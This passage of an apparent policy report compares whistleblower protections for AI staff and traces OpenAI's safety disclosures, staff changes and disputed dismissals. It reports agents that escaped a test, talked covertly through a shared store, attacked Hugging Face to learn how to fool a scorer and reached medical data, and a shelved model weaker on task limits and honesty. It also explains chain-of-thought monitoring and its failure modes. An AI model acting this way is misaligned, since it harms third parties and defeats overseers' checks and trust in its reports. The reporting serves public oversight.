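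Legislators had another chance to add protections in March, when they replaced the law with a text modelled on California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeats many of SB 53's opening findings almost word for word, but leaves out the finding that whistleblower protections are a key instrument for transparency.

New York's general whistleblower law partly makes up for this omission because it is broader than California's. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no one has broken a law. It sets no minimum number of casualties, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers significant harm to a single person. Before going to a public body, a worker normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, except in emergencies and some other cases.

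The RAISE Act's new duties also give New York workers more violations to report. An AI researcher there may therefore be better protected than one in San Francisco, even though the act does not mention whistleblowers. But the many AI company staff in California could not normally rely on New York law.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former employees and suppliers' workers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. The Institute for Law & AI regrets that SB 53 does not protect family members, since spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

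The Directive protects people who report a suspected breach of EU law, so on its face it does not cover warnings about lawful dangers. But the AI Act leaves fewer dangers from advanced AI lawful in Europe. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include severe harm to public health and safety. If a company knows that its model can help someone make a biological weapon and releases it without better safeguards, an employee could reasonably suspect that the company has broken this rule. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without strictly violating them.

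The EU is also the only one of these jurisdictions whose whistleblower rules protect some people who go public, generally when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the companies that make general-purpose models, opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people report suspected breaches anonymously and then exchange messages with officials. For about the first eight months, anyone using it to report a breach of the AI Act had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection, because the Directive did not yet cover such breaches.

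The tool could be useful to an OpenAI employee in California, since the AI Act applies to models that the company offers in Europe. But the employee would struggle to enforce the Directive's protection from dismissal against an American employer, because each EU country carries out the Directive through its own law.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people and more kinds of warning than SB 53. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. They could report a violation of federal law. They could also report that a company had not responded appropriately to a danger, if the danger was substantial and specific and threatened national security or the public's health or safety. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't limit the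 danger to particular causes.

The bill also covers security failures that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. These would include the weak access controls at OpenAI that William Saunders described in his Senate testimony and the content of Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo, though the bill would not have protected Aschenbrenner for sharing a document with outside researchers.

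The bill protects people who report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, or people inside the company with the power to act. It also bars retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which could stop a company from shutting a former employee out of a tender offer for reporting to Congress. The bill would not protect a former employee who had only criticised the company in the press.

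Whistleblowers would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, they could go to federal court for a jury trial. Those who won would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Contracts could not waive these rights, and an arbitration clause like the one in OpenAI's 2024 release could not keep a case out of court.

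The value of double back pay depends heavily on whether a court counts equity. A typical OpenAI package is a $300,000 salary and about $500,000 a year in equity. After a year out of work, an employee with that package would get $600,000 if back pay meant salary alone, and about $1.6 million if it included equity. The bill does not specify whether equity counts. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think employees could probably recover equity that had already vested, but found the law on unvested equity unsettled. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because the uncertainty is most likely to deter senior staff.

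Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, support the bill but recommend changes. Their main objection to its wording is that a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had responded badly. A company could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The objection somewhat overstates the problem, since the bill protects people who reasonably believe that the company's conduct qualifies, even if they are wrong. Still, other federal whistleblower laws do not have this requirement, and courts could take years to settle what an appropriate response is.

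The bill also does not cover violations of state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections. It makes a contract unenforceable against a whistleblower only where the contract conflicts with the bill's rights, and it does not forbid companies from writing intimidating contracts. An employee who believed such a contract was valid might never come forward. SB 53 and the SEC's Rule 21F-17 are stronger on this point.

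Many researchers at AI companies hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so dismissal could also force them to leave the United States. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such workers stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while their complaint is pending.

Congress had not passed the bill by mid-July 2026, 14 months after Grassley introduced it. In March 2026, Cooley reported that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without passing something like Grassley's bill, covered employees in California could lose their only AI-specific protection.

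### One warning under each law

In the earlier example, a researcher finds that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the company knowingly releases the model anyway. Suppose the researcher has good reason to believe that the help is expert-level and that the weapon could kill hundreds of people, but can't identify any law that the release breaks. The table covers this case, assuming that the researcher works where each law applies.

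| Law | Tells a manager | Tells a government official | Tells an outside evaluator | Tells a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unclear | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Protected | Protected, if the official is at the Attorney General's office or a federal authority | Not protected | Not protected |
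| New York's RAISE Act | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| New York's general law | Protected | Protected, normally after trying to tell the employer | Not protected | Not protected |
| EU rules | Protected if the researcher reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Same | Generally not protected | Protected for a suspected breach, if official channels have failed or another exception applies |
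| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Protected if the researcher reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately | Same for federal officials, unclear for state officials | Not protected | Not protected |

The researcher in this example is the easiest case for SB 53. The law would probably not protect a contractor doing the same work, or an employee who discovered a danger to 30 people instead of hundreds. New York's law would probably still protect both, and the federal bill would too if Congress passed it.

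The Right to Warn signatories wanted staff to be able to take concerns to a suitable independent organisation, but none of these laws clearly gives staff that right. An independent evaluator would need the company's cooperation to investigate, but may understand a failed test better than anyone at the Attorney General's office.

The evaluators' staff have a similar problem. Gitau and colleagues write that these staff might, for example, see a company publish only its favourable test results or misrepresent the results to a regulator. The federal bill would not protect them against that company, because they work for someone else. SB 53 does not protect them either. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a private AI system under a written agreement. They compare this with a 2013 law that protects federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing, even though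 those employees are not government staff.

### Evidence from 30 earlier whistleblowers

Few people have yet had a chance to use the newest of these laws, so the best evidence on what helps whistleblowers comes from other industries. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They used interviews, press reports and academic sources to fill in 58 fields for each case, including the whistleblower's motives and what happened afterwards.

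At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, often alongside other motives. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and at least 13% received death threats. Because some information was missing, the lower end of each range counts only confirmed cases, and the upper end adds all the unclear ones.

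Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside. They tended to turn to more independent recipients over time. SB 53 protects the early steps, but if neither the company nor the government acted, it would not protect an employee who then took the warning to anyone else.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample has serious limits. It includes only people whose reports eventually succeeded, so it cannot show how they differ from those who failed or kept quiet. It also over-represents famous cases, and a dramatic dismissal may help make a case famous, so the true rate of retaliation could be lower. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on a figure near 60%.

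The study's recommendations also draw on economic research and the SEC's whistleblower programme. The AI laws lack several of the features the study recommends.

| Recommended feature | SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A share of the penalty as a reward | No | No | No |
| Anonymous reports to the government | No guarantee | Yes, through the AI Office's tool | No guarantee |
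| Efforts to make staff aware of their rights | Yes, through a workplace notice or a yearly written one | Yes | No |
| Official advice for people considering a report | No | Yes | No |
| A well-staffed office for AI whistleblowers | No | Partly, through the AI Office | No |

Advice would be especially useful in California, where employees have to judge whether the law covers them and whether a danger is large enough to qualify. Staffing matters because few reports are useful. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 25,000 tips and paid awards to only 47 people, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 is too small to sort through the tips.

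It is harder to reward people for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to, and Beri and Baker suggest a larger share for AI unless the penalties are very high. The SEC's share of SB 53's maximum $1 million penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, no more than a year's salary for a typical OpenAI employee. If the company had broken no law, there would be no penalty to share, so California would have to pay the reward from public money or continue to rely on people who report dangers because they think they should.

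## Whether the public learned more about OpenAI's safety work

Outsiders know far more about OpenAI's safety work in late 2026 than in early 2024. They can read its old exit agreements, sworn accounts of how its executives treated safety reviews, and an independent study of how its AI agents broke into another company's servers. But much of this came out only because someone leaked a document, filed a lawsuit or accepted an invitation from OpenAI.

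| Channel | What it added | How far outsiders can check it | Does it continue without a volunteer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' accounts | The exit terms, the refused chips and the arguments over release rules | Well where there are documents, poorly where there are only memories | No |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Sworn accounts of Altman's dealings with the board and with safety reviews | Witnesses faced questions under oath, but the court never decided who was right | No, the court dismissed the case in May 2026 |
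| OpenAI's publications | Its risk rules, its test results and its own account of the break-in | Mostly against OpenAI's earlier statements | Partly, because California now requires a published safety framework |
| Outside evaluators | How many agents took part in the break-in, and why | The evaluators saw the raw records, but the public has to rely on the evaluators | No, OpenAI has to let them in |

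### Insiders' accounts and the OpenAI Files

In June 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, gathered much of what insiders had disclosed into *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website about the company's governance, leadership and safety record. The site draws on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that media outlets had already published much of the material.

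The collection is most useful for comparing OpenAI's promises over time. In 2019 the company wrote that it had designed its new subsidiary to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. In December 2024 it planned a corporation that would "balance" shareholders' interests against other people's interests and a public benefit. Readers can check both statements against OpenAI's announcements.

Other entries are harder to check. One quotes Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, saying that she did not "feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and links to an article in The Atlantic that reported a remark she had made to staff in 2023. The compilers were also campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring, though they state that they took no money or help from Musk or any competitor. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

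Some private notes made at the time have come out, and they are better evidence than later recollections. Tech Brew summarised an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that drew on notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and by then ran Anthropic, a competitor he co-founded. Amodei had pushed for a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company would stop competing with another developer that was closer to building AGI safely, and help it instead. As OpenAI closed its 2019 deal with Microsoft, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger. The charter had been public for years, but the public learned of the veto only from his notes, about seven years after the deal.

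Insiders can also be poorly informed. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and said they "could never really tell what we had promised" or whether OpenAI had done it. Someone in that position could describe the confusion but not tell the public whether the company had kept a particular commitment.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and his colleagues of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and by then had a competing AI company.

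Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that Lawrence Lessig had asked the court in April 2025 to accept the former employees' brief. One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements and declared that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. Markov worked for Anthropic, but much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, and he expected to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

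Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She found that it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions she was then deciding. The press had already reported its contents, so the filing informed the public even though it had no effect on the case.

Several senior people gave testimony in the spring 2026 trial. In her deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, the lawyers had given no such clearance, and Murati answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Tasha McCauley, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Rosie Campbell said she had worried that the directors who joined after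 the board crisis lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026).

Some of the most damaging material was weaker evidence than it seemed. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said no board should tolerate such conduct. But according to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer was assuming the lawyer's account was true, so his opinion is not evidence that the review was skipped.

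Safety was also a side issue in the case. Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to turn the trial into a debate about safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Witnesses mostly discussed it when it related to OpenAI's mission or Altman's honesty, and the public heard much less about how well OpenAI tested its models.

On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not consider the merits, so the court did not decide whether Murati's account or Altman's was correct.

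The lawsuit produced a fuller public record of the 2023 board crisis than OpenAI's own inquiry did. WilmerHale's investigation of the events behind Altman's dismissal ended without a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary. At the trial, witnesses risked prosecution for lying, and opposing lawyers could challenge them. But the case depended on a very rich competitor with a grievance, and OpenAI's critics cannot count on another such plaintiff.

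### What OpenAI publishes itself

OpenAI's main regular safety publications are its Preparedness Framework and its system cards, which describe the tests it has run on a model. System cards sometimes include results from outside testers. In a filing published as OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to the company.

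The gaps in these publications were clear in April 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. It had earlier released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing a safety report that did call the tool a frontier model. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this was not a "very fair" description and pointed to a new edition of the Preparedness Framework, but the framework sets out rules and could not show how long any test had lasted.

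The new edition explained more fully how OpenAI makes decisions about risky models, but it did not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that advises on those decisions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was broadly pleased with the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The new edition had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Adler could spot the change because both editions were public. Outsiders can check any published commitment this way, but they can't check what the company does in private.

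Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required OpenAI to publish a safety framework and follow it, so public information about the company's safety work depends less on its goodwill. The law does not require OpenAI to publish everything an outsider would need to judge whether it is complying.

Companies may also learn about their own failures from outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, found on 20 July that its own agents had done it, and said so publicly on 21 July.

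In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the 37-page report left out the researchers' instructions to the agents, any computer code, and the agents' real messages, some of which OpenAI staff had already shown at a security conference. Hugging Face's own shorter account, published a month earlier, included code and evidence from its systems. A victim with its own records can therefore expose an incident even if the company responsible discloses little.

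OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident, in which its agents got into Australian government medical data. It apparently did not tell Australian officials for weeks, according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour independently. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as the company's report.

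The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. This was impossible for many of the programs. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some noticed that they shared a store of software packages and began leaving messages for one another there. About 1,200 agents joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

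METR's investigation changed the public account of both the scale and the motive. It raised the number of agents from the one or two in earlier reports to roughly 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The Decoder had described the goal as stealing the test's answers. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to generate any flag within hours of setting up the board. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got it as well, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

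The investigators had much better access than an ordinary outsider:

- They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and some 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with the models' unedited reasoning.
- They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.
- They could ask for more data. The first set held about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 more, some of them duplicates, after METR reported that its data was incomplete.

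METR tested whether the final collection of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random and checking whether the agents that wrote them were in it. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check is useful when a company chooses which records to hand over, but OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR acknowledges that Sol made errors and says it could not rule out that Sol deliberately deceived the investigators.

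OpenAI had a large say in what METR investigated. The two agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked, so the public could not learn from the investigation whether the company had fixed the problem. They also left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern and how the models had acquired this behaviour in training. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

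OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what METR published, except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public version to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some background on how the main model had been trained. METR states that, apart from these cuts and any others noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That statement is valuable because signing it would have embarrassed METR if OpenAI had cut a central finding.

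METR took no fee, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its need to be invited back may be a bigger concern than money. METR says that it did not want to discourage companies from calling in investigators and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

An inquiry like this can tell the public more than a resigning employee can, because the investigators see the records and can publish some of them with permission. But no law described in the earlier sections required OpenAI to invite METR. Chan reported that when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, including one who had dealt with METR, the three urged the company to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors inside.

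### Changes to the safety teams after 2024

The public usually learned about changes to OpenAI's safety teams from journalists or from the people who had moved. The clearest example is the leadership of the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in spring 2025 and disclosed this on LinkedIn some weeks later, writing that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team.

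OpenAI then told Obsolete that it had brought decisions about safety rules together under the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, and spread the preparedness work across several teams. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. It disbanded the team five months later, according to the Financial Times.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told the technology news site TNW, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams responsible for each subject. The two accounts differ mainly on whether this still counts as a team. Scandinaro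 stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

Splitting up the work could improve it, since people who assess biological or cyber risks would work more closely with the engineers building the models. It also makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible. A single team with a known head gives regulators and reporters someone to question when a dangerous model is released. The press report named the executive in charge of this work, which OpenAI had not previously done.

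In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. Josh Achiam, who was leading the new Mission Alignment team in late 2024 and later became chief futurist, also left. These changes make it hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI did less safety work, because the company publishes no regular figures on the size of its safety staff or their computing power.

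### The shelved model and the promised auditors

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the limits of its task, and the other tested whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

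The decision to withhold the model, announced the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, went against the company's commercial interests, so it is better evidence of caution than a written policy would be. Jackson credits the company for it but objects that a private firm with every incentive to release its best model was making the choice alone. The public learned from the announcement that a model had failed, but outsiders could not judge how badly, or whether the models OpenAI did release had only just passed.

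No public evidence connects the decision to pressure from staff. Jain attributed it to test results, and it followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations. The dispute over the three dismissed researchers became public only in October. The release commitment that Saunders and his colleagues had won may have made such a decision easier, but Jain's explanation concerned deception and overstepping, and nobody involved has credited the commitment.

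OpenAI has also promised the White House that it will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Saunders and Helen Toner had both asked the Senate for outside testing or audits two years earlier, but this is weak evidence that they influenced the promise. Many other people wanted audits too, and the incidents of 2026 gave the government a more immediate reason to act.

Auditors could give the public a source of information that does not depend on a resignation, a lawsuit or an invitation after an accident. But if OpenAI can choose the questions and remove findings before publication, as it could with METR, the public may learn only that an audit took place.

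## What happened to staff who spoke out or worked with outside evaluators in 2025 and 2026

People who resigned from OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 criticised it far more openly than most who left before May 2024. People who still worked there ran a bigger risk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of October, members of Congress were still asking the company what the three had allegedly shared.

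### Public resignations and a disputed firing

Tom Cunningham, an economist who studied the effects of AI, left OpenAI in 2025. In December of that year, Wired reported that he had told colleagues about a growing tension between doing rigorous research and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI should build solutions to the problems it raised as well as describe them.

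Two more cases became public in the same week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, quit after two years and explained why in an essay for the New York Times. The broadcaster KFGO quotes her "deep reservations" about advertisements in ChatGPT, which she thought had "a potential for manipulating users". When OpenAI announced the advertisements, it said they would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

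In the other case, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false". The available evidence does not establish whether her opposition to the plan contributed to her firing.

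By 2026, leaving an AI company with a public statement had become common. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people "loud quitting" at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, posted a two-page letter with footnotes. David Robinson published an essay about his resignation from OpenAI in October 2026.

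OpenAI's old exit agreement would have forbidden an essay like Hitzig's, so her case is good evidence that former staff can now criticise the company's decisions. But she was writing about a product that anyone could see, and could make her argument without revealing a secret. Her case is little evidence of what happens to people whose concerns depend on confidential facts, or who raise them while they still work there.

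### The work of the three researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety, and much of their work involved people outside the company. They describe this work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published on 8 October 2026.

Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI and co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy. He was the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies misaligned behaviour in AI systems, and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

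Korbak and Balesni specialised in monitoring models through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A person or another model can read this text and may catch a plan to cheat or to attack a system. The method fails if the written reasoning stops matching what the model does, or if a new design lets the model do most of its reasoning without words. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models, and Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep monitorability from getting worse.

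Any company that made such commitments alone would give an advantage to competitors that refused. Balesni therefore had to talk to people at other companies about a subject on which OpenAI had secrets. Korbak had to answer METR's questions about an incident that had embarrassed his employer. Both often had to judge what they could tell outsiders.

### OpenAI's stated grounds

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, wrote that, according to the Journal's sources, the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's statement was less specific, saying that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust that its work required.

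The researchers published their letter a week later, and OpenAI answered within hours. It wrote on X that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied retaliation, saying it had not dismissed employees for raising concerns and does not do so. The company also praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

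OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not describe the violations or connect the dismissals to the researchers' dealings with METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Korbak gave a different account, writing that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. The head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

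Wang said OpenAI's reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and she had asked IT to end that access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's messages kept arriving in the same inbox as her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access.

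Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. The letter says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Later in October, a further allegation emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt were set to delete automatically, according to Constantin. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, the other safety organisation that OpenAI had brought in after the Hugging Face attack. The three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

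| Allegation | Who made it public | The researchers' answer | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak communicated with METR in the wrong way | Korbak, who says OpenAI told him so | It was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | His messages, and the policies in force when he sent them |
| Wang opened an executive's email | Wang, who says OpenAI told her so | The access was authorised and the click was an accident | The access logs and her requests to IT |
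| All three used disappearing messages with Greenblatt | Press reports | They gave no confidential information to outsiders | Any surviving copies of the chats |
| They leaked to The Information about less monitorable model designs | The three, answering accounts in circulation | They were not the source and do not know who was | Evidence from any investigation of the leak |
| Someone shared a memo meant for the board | The three, answering rumours | OpenAI never raised it with them, and the assumption behind it is mistaken | A record of who opened and sent the memo |

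OpenAI holds most of these records. If Wang's account is accurate, for example, the company should have two requests from her to remove the access, and publishing them would be unlikely to reveal a trade secret. OpenAI may have other reasons to keep quiet. Employers often avoid discussing former employees' conduct in detail, and some of the evidence may be confidential. Its silence does not show that it has no case, but it leaves outsiders with little besides general statements to weigh against the researchers' detailed explanations.

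The researchers' denials also differ in strength. They argue that they had no motive to leak to The Information, because the article damaged their efforts to agree on limits with other companies. This argument is reasonable, but people sometimes leak things that turn out to harm their cause.

### Clear policies or rules made along the way

OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was writing its internal policies "in real time". This is the most important disagreement in the dispute, because the same message to METR could be ordinary cooperation or misconduct, depending on the rules.

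In a hypothetical case, an evaluator receives a batch of transcripts and asks its contact at the company whether the batch is complete. The contact knows that more transcripts exist on another system. Telling the evaluator would reveal internal information that nobody has formally approved for release, but saying nothing would let the evaluator publish conclusions based on partial data. If the contact waits four days for the legal team to answer, the evaluator may lose much of a short visit.

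METR received incomplete data at first, and OpenAI supplied the rest after METR pointed out the problem. Nothing suggests that Korbak acted improperly. But someone in his position would often have faced choices like this, and a company that wanted a useful investigation would have had to let its contact make some of them.

OpenAI also has a good argument. An evaluator's access depends on an agreement about what it may see. If individual employees privately widen that access, the company can no longer tell who knows what, and it may become more reluctant to invite evaluators. Disappearing messages make this worse because the company cannot check afterwards what its staff revealed. Requiring employees to discuss sensitive work only through recorded channels would be reasonable if OpenAI had told them about the rule.

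Using disappearing messages proves little by itself. Some people turn them on for every conversation to guard against hackers, and researchers who handle sensitive material have more reason than most to do so. The setting would also delete evidence that could clear an innocent person.

The case resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 in some ways. He too had shared a document with outside researchers after removing a detail he considered sensitive, and said colleagues did this routinely. In both disputes, the employee decided what was safe to share and the company later decided the employee had been wrong. OpenAI had more than two years after Aschenbrenner's dismissal to write down what safety staff could show outside experts, but the policy on raising concerns it issued in January 2026 did not mention evaluators.

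### What the letter asked for

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they regarded as responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They asked OpenAI to keep its promises about outside auditors, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to explain how staff may work with external safety organisations. They also asked the company to circulate the letter internally, but did not ask for their jobs back.

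The request about auditors referred to Altman's promise on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI replied that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It also agreed that keeping advanced models monitorable needed a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

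Judging by their stated positions, the two sides disagreed less about policy than about conduct. The contracts could show how much their agreement on policy means in practice. An auditor with employee-like access will constantly talk to employees, who need to know whether they could lose their jobs for answering honestly. OpenAI could write into each contract that it will not punish staff for answering an auditor's questions in good faith, and name someone who can decide quickly when a question touches a trade secret.

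### The questions from House Democrats

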